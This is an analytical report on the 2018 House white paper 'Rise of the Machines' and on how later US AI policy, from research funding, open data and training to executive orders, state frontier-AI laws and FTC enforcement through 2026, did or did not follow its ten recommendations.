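# The 2018 House White Paper "Rise of the Machines" and What US AI Policy Did Next

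## What did the 2018 hearings and white paper say?

In September 2018, US Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, published *Rise of the Machines*, a 15-page white paper on artificial intelligence (AI). A white paper sets out a problem and recommends policy, but has no legal force. Hurd and Kelly (2018) argued that the United States could lose its lead in AI unless Congress and the White House gave the subject more attention and money. They drew on three public hearings from earlier that year, their staff's meetings with outside experts, and existing studies.

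### The subcommittee and its powers

Hurd chaired the Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Kelly was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Hurd's official House biography, *HURD, William Ballard*, lists a computer science degree from Texas A&M University, nine years in the CIA and work as a cybersecurity consultant before he won his seat in 2014. Nextgov's *Hurd on the Hill* (2015) called him Congress's "go-to IT expert" and reported that he had almost turned down the chairmanship. After leaving Congress in 2021, he joined the board of OpenAI, the AI lab that one of the witnesses at his hearings had come from.

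Hurd's subcommittee could hold hearings, take sworn testimony and give advice. Under the House Oversight Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2017), it had "oversight jurisdiction" over emerging technologies, privacy and federal information technology, whereas the Government Operations subcommittee also had legislative jurisdiction. Hurd's subcommittee could work on a bill only if the full committee's chair referred one, and it then had to report back to the full committee. Spending was the Appropriations Committee's responsibility. Formally printing an oversight report required a majority vote of the full committee. Hurd and Kelly issued theirs as a white paper under their own names, and it could change policy only by persuading others to act.

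### Three hearings

The House Subcommittee on Information Technology held the first of its *Game Changers* (2018) hearings on February 14. The hearing covered what AI is, what people already use it for and where it goes wrong. Amir Khosrowshahi, chief technology officer of Intel's AI products group, attributed the recent advances to computing power, data and better algorithms. The other witnesses were Ian Buck of NVIDIA, whose graphics processors companies use to train AI systems; Charles Isbell, a computing professor and executive associate dean at Georgia Tech; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit.

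In her opening statement, Kelly warned about bias, which she tied to the lack of women and minorities in the industry and to "black box" software whose workings outsiders cannot check. As a remedy, Isbell said people should be able to inspect an algorithm, see what kind of data trained it, and get a reason for each decision. He said it is useful to know, for example, that a medical system learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. Etzioni also wanted transparency but warned Congress against legislating it.

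On March 7 the House Subcommittee on Information Technology turned to the government's own use of AI, with four federal officials as witnesses:

- John Everett, of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency
- Keith Nakasone, of the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for other agencies
- James Kurose, of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research
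- Douglas Maughan, of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where he directed the research agency's cybersecurity division

Hurd admitted that he had expected to find little AI in federal offices. The officials described mostly small projects, such as an NSF trial that used AI to help choose reviewers for grant proposals. Everett said the first wave of AI, from the 1950s, used rules that experts wrote by hand. In the second, from the 1990s, programs learned from large amounts of data. Everett said those programs could not explain their conclusions, and a change too small for a person to notice could cause one to mistake a panda for a monkey. Kelly focused more on funding and attacked the research cuts in President Trump's proposed budget.

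At the last hearing, on April 18, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology asked what government should do about AI and what it should leave to industry. Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group of 2,200 companies, wanted light regulation. Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, wanted shared norms for researchers and a "measurement moonshot", a large public effort to track what AI can do. Terah Lyons spoke for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which technology companies, academics and civil society groups develop good practices.

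The fourth witness was Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard, who thought most companies needed to do much more to protect personal data. One technique he favored was differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to each person's record so that nobody can work out an individual's answer but the totals stay useful. Hurd closed his opening remarks by promising to publish a summary and next steps "in the coming weeks", but publication took five months.

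### The paper's argument

Hurd and Kelly defined AI as computing that "works and reacts in humanlike ways" and distinguished two kinds. Narrow AI does one specific task, such as translation or image recognition. General AI can do many tasks and move between them by reasoning. Witnesses had described general AI as underdeveloped, and Hurd and Kelly took all their examples from narrow AI, such as software, newly cleared for sale, that helps radiologists find wrist fractures.

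"Rise of the Machines" starts its case with national rivalry, saying that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed". The United States spent $497 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2015, more than any other country, but China's spending had grown by 200 percent since 2000, and the National Science Board expected China to move ahead by the end of 2018. These figures cover research of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. HPCwire, a trade publication on high-performance computing, remarked at the time on how broadly the paper linked overall R&D spending to AI. Hurd and Kelly wrote that the country could lose a major source of economic growth, an edge in cybersecurity and some influence over autonomous weapons, which they did not expect Russia or China to restrain.

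Hurd and Kelly then took up four challenges. On the workforce, their sources disagreed widely. A 2013 Oxford study estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from automation, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that about 14 percent of its members' jobs were at high risk. Deloitte studied 140 years of British census data and found that new technology had created more jobs than it eliminated. Hurd and Kelly did not choose between these findings, but argued that the uncertainty was a reason to spend more on education and retraining.

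On privacy, "Rise of the Machines" relied on Buchanan, who had listed three dangers in collecting personal data: theft by hackers, misuse by the collector, and reuse for a purpose other than the original one. The paper's main example was the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, which exposed the data of about 145.5 million Americans. The breach was an ordinary hack, so it shows the danger of storing so much data in one place better than any danger peculiar to AI.

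The example for bias fits more closely. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated a risk-scoring tool that some judges used in bail and sentencing. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labeled higher risk. To address bias, Hurd and Kelly adopted Isbell's remedy, inspectability, but asked for it only where governments use AI to make decisions about people.

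*Rise of the Machines* based its discussion of the fourth challenge, malicious use, largely on a 2018 study that OpenAI had co-written, which predicted cyberattacks that would be more effective, better targeted and harder to attribute. It also mentioned fake videos of real people and an experiment in which researchers used a few stickers to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign.

Hurd and Kelly wanted any regulation of AI to start from the government's approach to the internet in the 1990s. Congress passed laws in those years, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but these set a general legal framework and left the web's development to private companies. President Clinton told his administration to "do nothing that undermines the capacity of emerging technologies" to improve people's lives. Hurd and Kelly did not ask whether this restraint had drawbacks, although their own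 pages on data breaches and Russian disinformation describe problems that developed on the lightly regulated internet.

### The ten recommendations

The authors scattered their advice through the text without numbering it. Sorted by subject, it comes to ten items.

1. Raise federal R&D spending steadily, at the NSF, DARPA, the National Institutes of Health and four other agencies. Hurd and Kelly put this first in importance but gave no amount.
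2. Pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes non-sensitive federal data public by default and machine-readable, and implement it as quickly as possible. The House had already passed it unanimously.
3. Hold a grand challenge, a prize contest in which teams use data to solve a problem. The model was DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars. In its first year no car got further than 7.5 miles; eighteen months later five teams finished a 132-mile course.
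4. Invest in education and retraining for American workers, and in AI skills for the government's own staff.
5. Review federal privacy laws, regulations and court decisions to see how they already apply to AI, and update the regulations where necessary.
6. Make the algorithms behind governments' consequential decisions about people accountable and inspectable.
7. Consider how people could use AI to do harm, and prepare to limit the damage.
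8. Check whether existing regulation already covers a risk before changing or adding to it.
9. Agree on a standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before making any new regulation, with a key role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.
10. Give AI more attention in both Congress and the White House. Every congressional committee should examine AI within its own field. Hurd and Kelly counted six hearings on AI in Congress to date, half of them their own.

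Several of these recommendations came almost directly from the witnesses. Khosrowshahi had asked for the data act by name, and Buck had asked for more research money. Clark had also proposed competitions, though on a larger scale than a single grand challenge. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* quoted him telling the subcommittee that every agency could run its own, "not one single moonshot" but many.

### Reception in 2018

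The House Oversight Committee's September 25 announcement, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), promised "concrete recommendations" on each of the four challenges. MeriTalk's *New Congressional Report on AI Urges More Federal Engagement* repeated the phrase the same day. Nextgov's *Hurd, Kelly* (2018) was more critical, pointing out that the white paper called for more federal workers with AI skills but outlined no steps for getting them, and that much of its advice overlapped with reports from the Obama administration two years earlier.

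Hurd told reporters the country was in "a race" and needed a national strategy like the ones for quantum computing and nanotechnology. He also left part of item 6 unresolved. According to Federal Times, he said the question of whether the public would see the information from inspectable algorithms still had to be asked.

Reviewers described the white paper differently. Clark (2018) recommended reading it in full in his newsletter, *Import AI 114*, noted that China "looms large" in it, and disclosed that he had testified. HPCwire found it short of alarmist but "full of worry", and expected broader government oversight to follow. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, went further and presented it as a call for tighter controls and regulation. That reading fits poorly with the paper, which uses the 1990s internet as its model and calls for a measurement standard before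 any new rule. However, the magazine had interviewed Kelly, who stressed government-wide rules. Its outside expert, the computer scientist James Hendler, called the paper "pretty good".

Nextgov reported that Hurd thought legislation unlikely that year but hoped the work would be a foundation "for other committees to run with". Other committees would have to take it up, because the Government Operations subcommittee absorbed the IT subcommittee in the Congress that opened in January 2019, as Inside Cybersecurity reported in *House OGR eliminates IT subcommittee*. Both authors moved to other committees, Hurd to Appropriations.

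### How to judge the advice

Each recommendation raises four questions. Did the government take the recommended action? If so, how soon after September 2018 did it act? Did the action last, or did a later Congress or president undo it? Can anyone trace the action to the paper?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because many others were asking for the same things. The Obama administration's reports had already called for more research funding and clear data standards. Ten weeks after the white paper, New (2018) argued in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, written for a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, that the federal government should support AI development and adoption. A later law that matches one of the ten items may therefore have had nothing to do with Hurd and Kelly. Better evidence of influence would be a citation of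 their paper, shared wording, or one of their names on the bill.

Some items are also much easier to satisfy than others. Item 2 names a bill and item 9 puts two events in order, so later events could clearly show that either was not met. Item 1 gives a direction of change but no amount. Under item 7, the government should think about misuse and prepare for it, but the item specifies no agency, budget or deadline. One threat assessment from one department would arguably be enough. Almost any government would produce that much unprompted, so meeting item 7 proves very little.

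## Did Washington provide the money, data, training and leadership the paper asked for?

### Research money

Hurd and Kelly put research money first. One of their witnesses, James Kurose of the NSF, had told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology in March 2018 that his agency spent about $122 million on core AI research in the fiscal year that ended in September 2017. The NSF had not funded another $174 million of AI proposals rated competitive or highly competitive. According to Kelly's figures, President Trump's budget would cut R&D outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent.

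Members of the subcommittee disagreed about what to conclude from this. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, pointed out that the internet and GPS both began as federal research, and said nobody could know which future invention a funding cut would prevent. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, asked the four officials whether any of them would turn down more money. None would, which he took as proof that Congress has to set priorities. That is a fair reply to most requests for funding, but it works less well here because the proposals behind Kurose's number had already passed a quality test.

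There is no official baseline for 2018, the year of the white paper, because nobody could say then how much the government spent on AI research in total. In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, directing federal agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, has published the totals since the fiscal 2020 budget.

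| Fiscal year | Federal AI R&D, $ millions | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,118 | Estimate of enacted funding, without defense |
| 2021 | 1,503 | President's request, without defense |
| 2023 | 3,122 | Actual, with defense |
| 2024 | 2,978 | Enacted, with defense |
| 2025 | 3,316 | President's request, with defense |
| 2026 | about 2,800 | President's request, with defense |

The first two figures come from AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), the next three from NITRD's online dashboard, and the last from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The jump after 2021 is partly an accounting change, because defense agencies only began reporting their AI budgets with the fiscal 2023 budget. The government's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, had earlier put the unreported budgets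 at nearly $1 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The totals also include work in fields such as robotics that only partly concerns AI.

Even so, funding grew. NITRD lists $550 million for the NSF's core AI research in fiscal 2024, compared with the $122 million Kurose reported for seven years earlier. The two figures use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is larger than the $174 million backlog he described.

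Funding grew unevenly rather than in the "steady increase" that Hurd and Kelly wanted. In its fiscal 2021 budget, the White House promised to double nondefense research spending on AI and quantum information by 2022. For AI, that meant an increase from $973.5 million to about $1.95 billion. President Biden requested roughly $1.7 billion for fiscal 2022, judging from the growth rate in GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022). Total AI research funding then fell by about 5 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Funding for the National AI Research Institutes, university centers that the NSF leads, dropped from $118.5 million to $69 million over the same period.

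Hurd and Kelly asked for more federal R&D of every kind, and AI is a small part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* put the total at an estimated $194.6 billion for fiscal 2024. AI's share was about 1.5 percent.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut computing research at most of the agencies that "Rise of the Machines" had said should get more money. The paper named seven agencies, and NITRD's tables list computing research budgets for six of them. Only DARPA's would have grown, from $1,363 million to $1,470 million. The NSF's would have fallen from $1,962 million to $836 million and that of the National Institutes of Health from $2,971 million to $1,755 million, with smaller cuts at NASA, NIST and DHS. Congress rejected most of the cut to the NSF. Trump had requested $3.9 billion for the agency as a whole,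 down from about $9 billion, and in January 2026 Congress gave it $8.75 billion. NITRD published its supplement explaining the request in May 2026, a year after the budget itself and four months after Congress had set the NSF's funding.

When Congress authorizes a program, it lets the program exist and sets a ceiling on its spending, but agencies can spend only what Congress then appropriates. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress authorized $868 million for AI work at the NSF in fiscal 2021, almost exactly the amount requested in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The ceiling for fiscal 2024 was just over $1 billion, nearly twice the $550 million in NITRD's core category, though the actual gap is smaller because some of the NSF's AI work sits in other categories. For the whole agency, Congress authorized more than $15 billion for fiscal 2024 and appropriated about $9 billion.

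The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in August 2018, proposed a more ambitious target. In March 2021 it recommended doubling nondefense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The administration requested less than a tenth of that amount for fiscal 2026, even with defense included. Washington did roughly what Hurd and Kelly asked on research funding until 2023, then stopped.

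### Open data

Washington started on the data recommendation much sooner. Trump signed the OPEN Government Data Act on January 14, 2019, less than four months after the white paper, as part of a larger law on using evidence in policymaking. Congress gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, until July 2019 to tell agencies how to build complete inventories of their data.

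Fifteen months after that deadline, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked on progress. GAO's *Open Data* (2020) credited the government with a central online catalog and a repository of tools for agencies. However, OMB had not issued the guidance on making data open by default, nor had it published the report on agencies' compliance that was due in January 2020. GAO recommended that it do both, and OMB did not comment. In a follow-up review, GAO repeated its recommendation on the guidance.

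OMB issued the guidance on January 15, 2025, five and a half years late and five days before Biden left office. *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (M-25-05), by OMB's director, Young (2025), lists innovation in AI among the purposes of open data. Hurd and Kelly had asked the administration to implement the law "as quickly as possible", and two administrations failed in this central duty. OMB was eighteen months past the deadline when Trump's first term ended, and it took four more years under Biden.

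The delay did less harm than its length suggests, because agencies were already posting data inventories. GAO found in 2020 that all 24 major agencies did so, as a 2013 OMB memorandum required, and OMB had told them to keep following that memorandum while they waited. But neither OMB nor GSA had a policy for routinely finding and correcting errors in the inventories, and GAO could learn little about how often agencies updated them. A researcher looking for data to train an AI system could find an inventory, but had no good way to tell whether it was complete or current.

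Young's memorandum addresses part of that problem. Agencies must list every collection of structured data they hold, except those on national security systems, and must add a new one within 90 days of creating or identifying it. But agencies can list a data set without releasing it. Young read the law's phrase "make available" as sometimes covering data that only an agency's own employees can access, as long as it is in an open format.

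The federal catalog only links to data, which stay on the agencies' websites. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) therefore raised the possibility that data could disappear from public view as those sites change between administrations. The council of agencies' chief data officers, which shares responsibility for one of the first tasks under the guidance, also lost its legal authorization on December 15, 2024, though FedScoop reported that OMB revived it in January with the same members and leaders.

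### A prize contest

Hurd and Kelly took the desert race as their model. John Everett of DARPA had explained the reasoning behind it at the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's March hearing. He said the government takes the risk out of a technology, and investors and companies can then take on the business risk of bringing it to market.

The closest match is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023, almost five years after the white paper. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave teams access to their models. Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal in August 2024 and advanced to a final a year later, with a first prize of $4 million. Prizes totaled $29.5 million, compared with $1 million for the first desert race.

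For the final, the organizers planted flaws in widely used programs. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. As in the desert race, performance improved sharply between rounds. The systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 percent in the final. A team led by Georgia Tech won.

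The contest matches the recommendation's general aim more than its details. Hurd and Kelly asked for a challenge "using data to solve a problem" in the same passage that urged Congress to open up government data. The Cyber Challenge used software code and commercial AI models and did not depend on federal data sets. It also had a clear predecessor at DARPA, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge for automated hacking and repair systems.

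### Training

The AI Training Act of October 2022 requires OMB to provide AI training for federal employees who buy and manage technology. It was sensible to start with them because they decide what agencies buy and on what terms. But the law came four years after the white paper and leaves out most of the federal workforce.

Washington has done less for workers outside government. In March 2018, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told the subcommittee about a bill he and Mitchell had introduced that would have required the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs and how to prepare workers for it. The bill never became law. For fiscal 2021, the White House proposed an additional $50 million for AI and quantum workforce development at the NSF, with a focus on community colleges.

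In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education that set up a White House task force and a national AI contest for students. It also told agencies to favor AI in existing grants for teacher training and in apprenticeship programs, but provided no new money. Nine days later he sent Congress his fiscal 2026 budget, which would give NITRD's category for education and workforce programs in computing $151 million, less than half of the $313.5 million it received in fiscal 2024. The category is wider than AI and the figure is a request, but the reduction is hard to reconcile with the order's goal of expanding AI education.

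Hurd and Kelly did not discuss whether retraining works. In 2017 the research firm Mathematica reported on a large randomized trial for the Labor Department, which followed job seekers in 28 local areas who used the main federal programs for adults and laid-off workers. Thirty months after they enrolled, access to money for training had not measurably raised their earnings, although one-on-one help from staff had. The trial covered job training in general and predates today's AI, so its results may not hold for AI courses for displaced workers. Still, it suggests that spending more on retraining is a weaker remedy than the white paper assumed.

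### Leadership

Hurd and Kelly asked the Trump administration for "conscious, direct, and spirited leadership," and within five months Trump issued Executive Order 13859. He attached no funds to the order, but he told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more data and computing power to researchers, and favor AI in fellowship and training programs. He also told NIST to draw up a plan for technical standards.

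The National AI Initiative Act gave much of this work a basis in law. Congress passed it in December 2020 as part of the annual defense bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2021. It created a coordinating office in the White House and an outside advisory committee, and wrote the national research institutes into law. It also requires consistent reporting of AI research spending, so a later president cannot end that reporting by revoking the 2019 order. The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges* describes the act as covering "basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation". That scope is limited, but it is close to what Hurd and Kelly had requested.

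Agencies were slow to follow through. In December 2022 three Stanford researchers, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, examined the 2019 order, a second Trump order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They identified 45 requirements in the three documents and searched public records for evidence that the government had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. The true rate was probably higher, because an agency may do the work without publishing it. But some requirements were to publish a document, and agencies that published nothing did not meet those. For example, 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan identifying their authority to regulate AI.

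A year later, GAO found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but many of their inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. As with the data act, the White House and Congress announced policies faster than the agencies carried them out.

Congress has clearly paid attention to AI. Hurd and Kelly had counted six hearings on the subject. There is no comparable later count, but the number of bills suggests how much interest grew. Omaar (2022), in *U.S. AI Policy Report Card*, found that 130 AI bills were proposed in 2021, up from one in 2015. Most bills never become law, so this measures interest better than results. *Rise of the Machines* had also asked every committee to examine AI within its own field. The House came closest to doing so in 2024, when it formed a task force of 24 members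 from 20 committees. The task force's report that December made 89 recommendations.

### How much was the paper's doing?

Most of these actions had older or more direct causes than the white paper, and Hurd and Kelly mentioned several of them. The Obama administration published a national plan for AI research in 2016. The Trump White House held an AI summit in May 2018 and set up an AI committee of senior officials. DARPA announced a $2 billion AI campaign on September 7, weeks before the white paper came out.

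The later documents refer to this earlier work. NITRD organizes its AI spending figures around the 2019 update of the Obama research plan. Young traced federal open data policy to 2013, and the House had passed the data act before the subcommittee held its first AI hearing. Although the executive order came five months after the white paper, the administration had already held a summit and formed a committee, and it needed no prompting from a House subcommittee.

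The white paper has one traceable link to later policy, through Hurd and Kelly, who wrote it. In 2020 they worked with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on a series of papers about AI and the workforce, national security, research and ethics. They then turned the proposals into House Resolution 1250, on the principles that should guide a national AI strategy, which the House adopted in December 2020. Such a resolution states the opinion of one chamber and is not legally binding.

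Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act in the same month. The leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, had introduced that act in March 2020, months before the House took up Hurd and Kelly's resolution. The resolution is clearer evidence that the House agreed with Hurd and Kelly than that they changed its mind.

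## Did later rules follow the paper's advice on regulation, privacy, bias and misuse?

Witnesses at the 2018 hearings disagreed about whether existing law was adequate for AI. In February, Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel urged the House Subcommittee on Information Technology to use "a light touch", arguing that heavy regulation would hold Americans back while other governments invested heavily in the field. Oren Etzioni thought AI was too vague and fast-moving to regulate as a field, and wanted rules for particular applications. His examples were self-driving cars, which faced a confusing mix of city and state rules, and a Barbie doll with a chip that might share what a child told it.

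Etzioni also wanted automated accounts to identify themselves as AI. Khosrowshahi disagreed, pointing to California's cancer warnings, which appear on so many products, including coffee, that people learn little from them.

Two months later Jack Clark of OpenAI told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient" because the technology was developing too quickly. He proposed shared norms and better measurement, and treated regulation as a more distant prospect. He said measurement would warn government early enough to make "the appropriate regulations before harm occurs".

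Hurd and Kelly agreed with Khosrowshahi and Etzioni that existing law should come first. Like Clark, they were interested in measurement, but they made it a precondition for new rules and left out his view that the existing tools would not be enough.

### Existing law first

The first Trump administration took the same approach. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, OMB director Vought (2020) told agencies to consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary, which would often require checking whether existing federal, state or local rules were adequate. Agencies were to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace, and to prefer voluntary standards developed with industry. If a new rule would cost more than it was worth, agencies could issue guidance, run pilot programs or exempt some AI products from existing rules.

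This memorandum, M-21-06, closely matched items 8 and 9 on the white paper's list, but it covered only narrow AI outside government. Vought was more worried about overregulation than Hurd and Kelly had been, and warned agencies against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard". Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the memorandum's scope reasonable but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

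Agencies had until May 17, 2021, to publish plans listing their legal powers over AI and any rules they were considering. Most of the agencies the Stanford researchers reviewed had not done so. Outsiders therefore had no easy way to learn how far existing law applied to AI, although the white paper's approach depended on knowing this.

On standards, NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after public workshops and several drafts. The framework is voluntary and has four functions, named govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, would first decide who is responsible for the system's risks. It would then work out whom the system could harm, test for those harms, and decide whether to fix the system, limit its use or drop it.

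### Biden's order and Trump's reversal

President Biden issued a much broader policy, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. Much of it fits the white paper's advice because it relied on powers that agencies already had. Biden asked housing and consumer finance regulators to address discrimination by algorithms that screen tenants or assess borrowers, and he told NIST to write additional voluntary guidelines.

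President Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs went further. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Using the law to monitor commercial software was new. The requirement also came before any agreed safety standard, contrary to item 9. Biden's officials instead used the amount of computation, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

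In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to find and undo anything done under the old order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Some of the work survived, and NIST still publishes its July 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

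In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome and set terms for denying some federal broadband money to states that had them. Vought had raised a milder version of this idea in 2020, when he noted that agencies could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws".

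Hurd and Kelly had not asked for this, and they addressed some of their advice to state and local agencies. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress could override one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### New rules in 2026

States continued to regulate after Trump's order. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in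 "New York RAISE Act". Illinois passed a similar law in July and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI".

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer (December 2026) compared in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would control developers:

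- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

Schiff's proposal is the furthest from Hurd and Kelly's advice. In the 1990s nobody needed federal approval to launch a website.

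The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a better test of whether existing law is enough. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. In April 2018 Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that the FTC could do "a pretty good job" on privacy. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, replied that the agency was comfortable only with telling companies afterwards what had gone wrong.

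Both men had a point. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The FTC needed no new AI law to do this, but it acted only after Rite Aid had used the system for years.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its year-old order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing Trump's AI policy. Yet in October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, October 2026, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, October 2026, "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding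 AI safety probe"). The FTC is thus using existing law to investigate the leading AI companies, but it still has to show that they did something unfair or deceptive.

### Is there an agreed safety standard?

There is no agreed standard yet, and NIST acknowledged in its framework a "current lack of consensus" on reliable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. The framework helps organizations manage risk but doesn't set a score that a safe product must reach.

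NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests individual models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST. In January 2026, NIST's guidelines for managing AI's cybersecurity risks were still a nonbinding preliminary draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). In April, NIST released a concept note for guidance on critical infrastructure. It is also revising its main framework.

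Some of that revision is political. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the agency's tasks under Trump's AI plan, which include removing references to misinformation and to diversity and equity, and developing the science of measuring AI models. Agreeing on a safety standard is harder if the list of relevant harms changes with the president.

California and New York dealt with the lack of a standard by having each developer write and publish its own safety framework. Ben Buchanan had raised a related danger at the April 2018 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, when Issa wanted to limit the liability of companies that followed best practices. Buchanan replied that the industry might agree on practices that were far from the best and consider its work done.

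The states have therefore not followed item 9, and they probably should not have. Hurd and Kelly set no deadline for the standard and did not say what to do if experts could not agree on one. Eight years later there is still no agreed standard, so a legislature that strictly followed their advice would still be waiting for one.

### Government algorithms

Hurd and Kelly were more willing to set requirements for the government's own AI. Charles Isbell had given them the reasoning when he told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that a program which explains why it rated an applicant as high risk is more useful and harder to abuse than one that gives only the rating.

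Etzioni objected that transparency can reduce accuracy. He asked members whether they would want their child diagnosed by a system that is easy to understand and 80 percent accurate, or by one that is less transparent but 99 percent accurate. Buchanan partly agreed, saying in April that patients might not care how a system detects cancer as long as it does it very well. But he had "extreme concern" about courts that use secret commercial software to sentence people.

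The first federal rules on the subject came in December 2020, when Trump signed Executive Order 13960. It set out principles for agencies' use of AI, including that the AI should be understandable, traceable and accountable. It also required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, apart from classified and sensitive ones. The order exempted defense and national security systems. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in 2022, and by December 2024 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses. The public can use the entries to learn which systems exist and roughly what they do, but not to inspect the systems themselves.

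Biden's OMB added stronger protections in March 2024. Young's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow them, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the system. Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which uses a single category, "high-impact AI".

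| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a compliance plan | Yes | Yes |
| Test risky systems and assess their impact | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review or appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No separate duty |
| Notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them | Yes | No |

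After the change of president, OMB still told agencies to keep updating their AI inventories and compliance plans, and HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) shows the health department doing so under an acting chief AI officer. But the duties that disappeared matter a great deal for bias, because a person who never learns that AI played a part in a decision has little reason to ask for an explanation. Agencies also got another year, until April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place.

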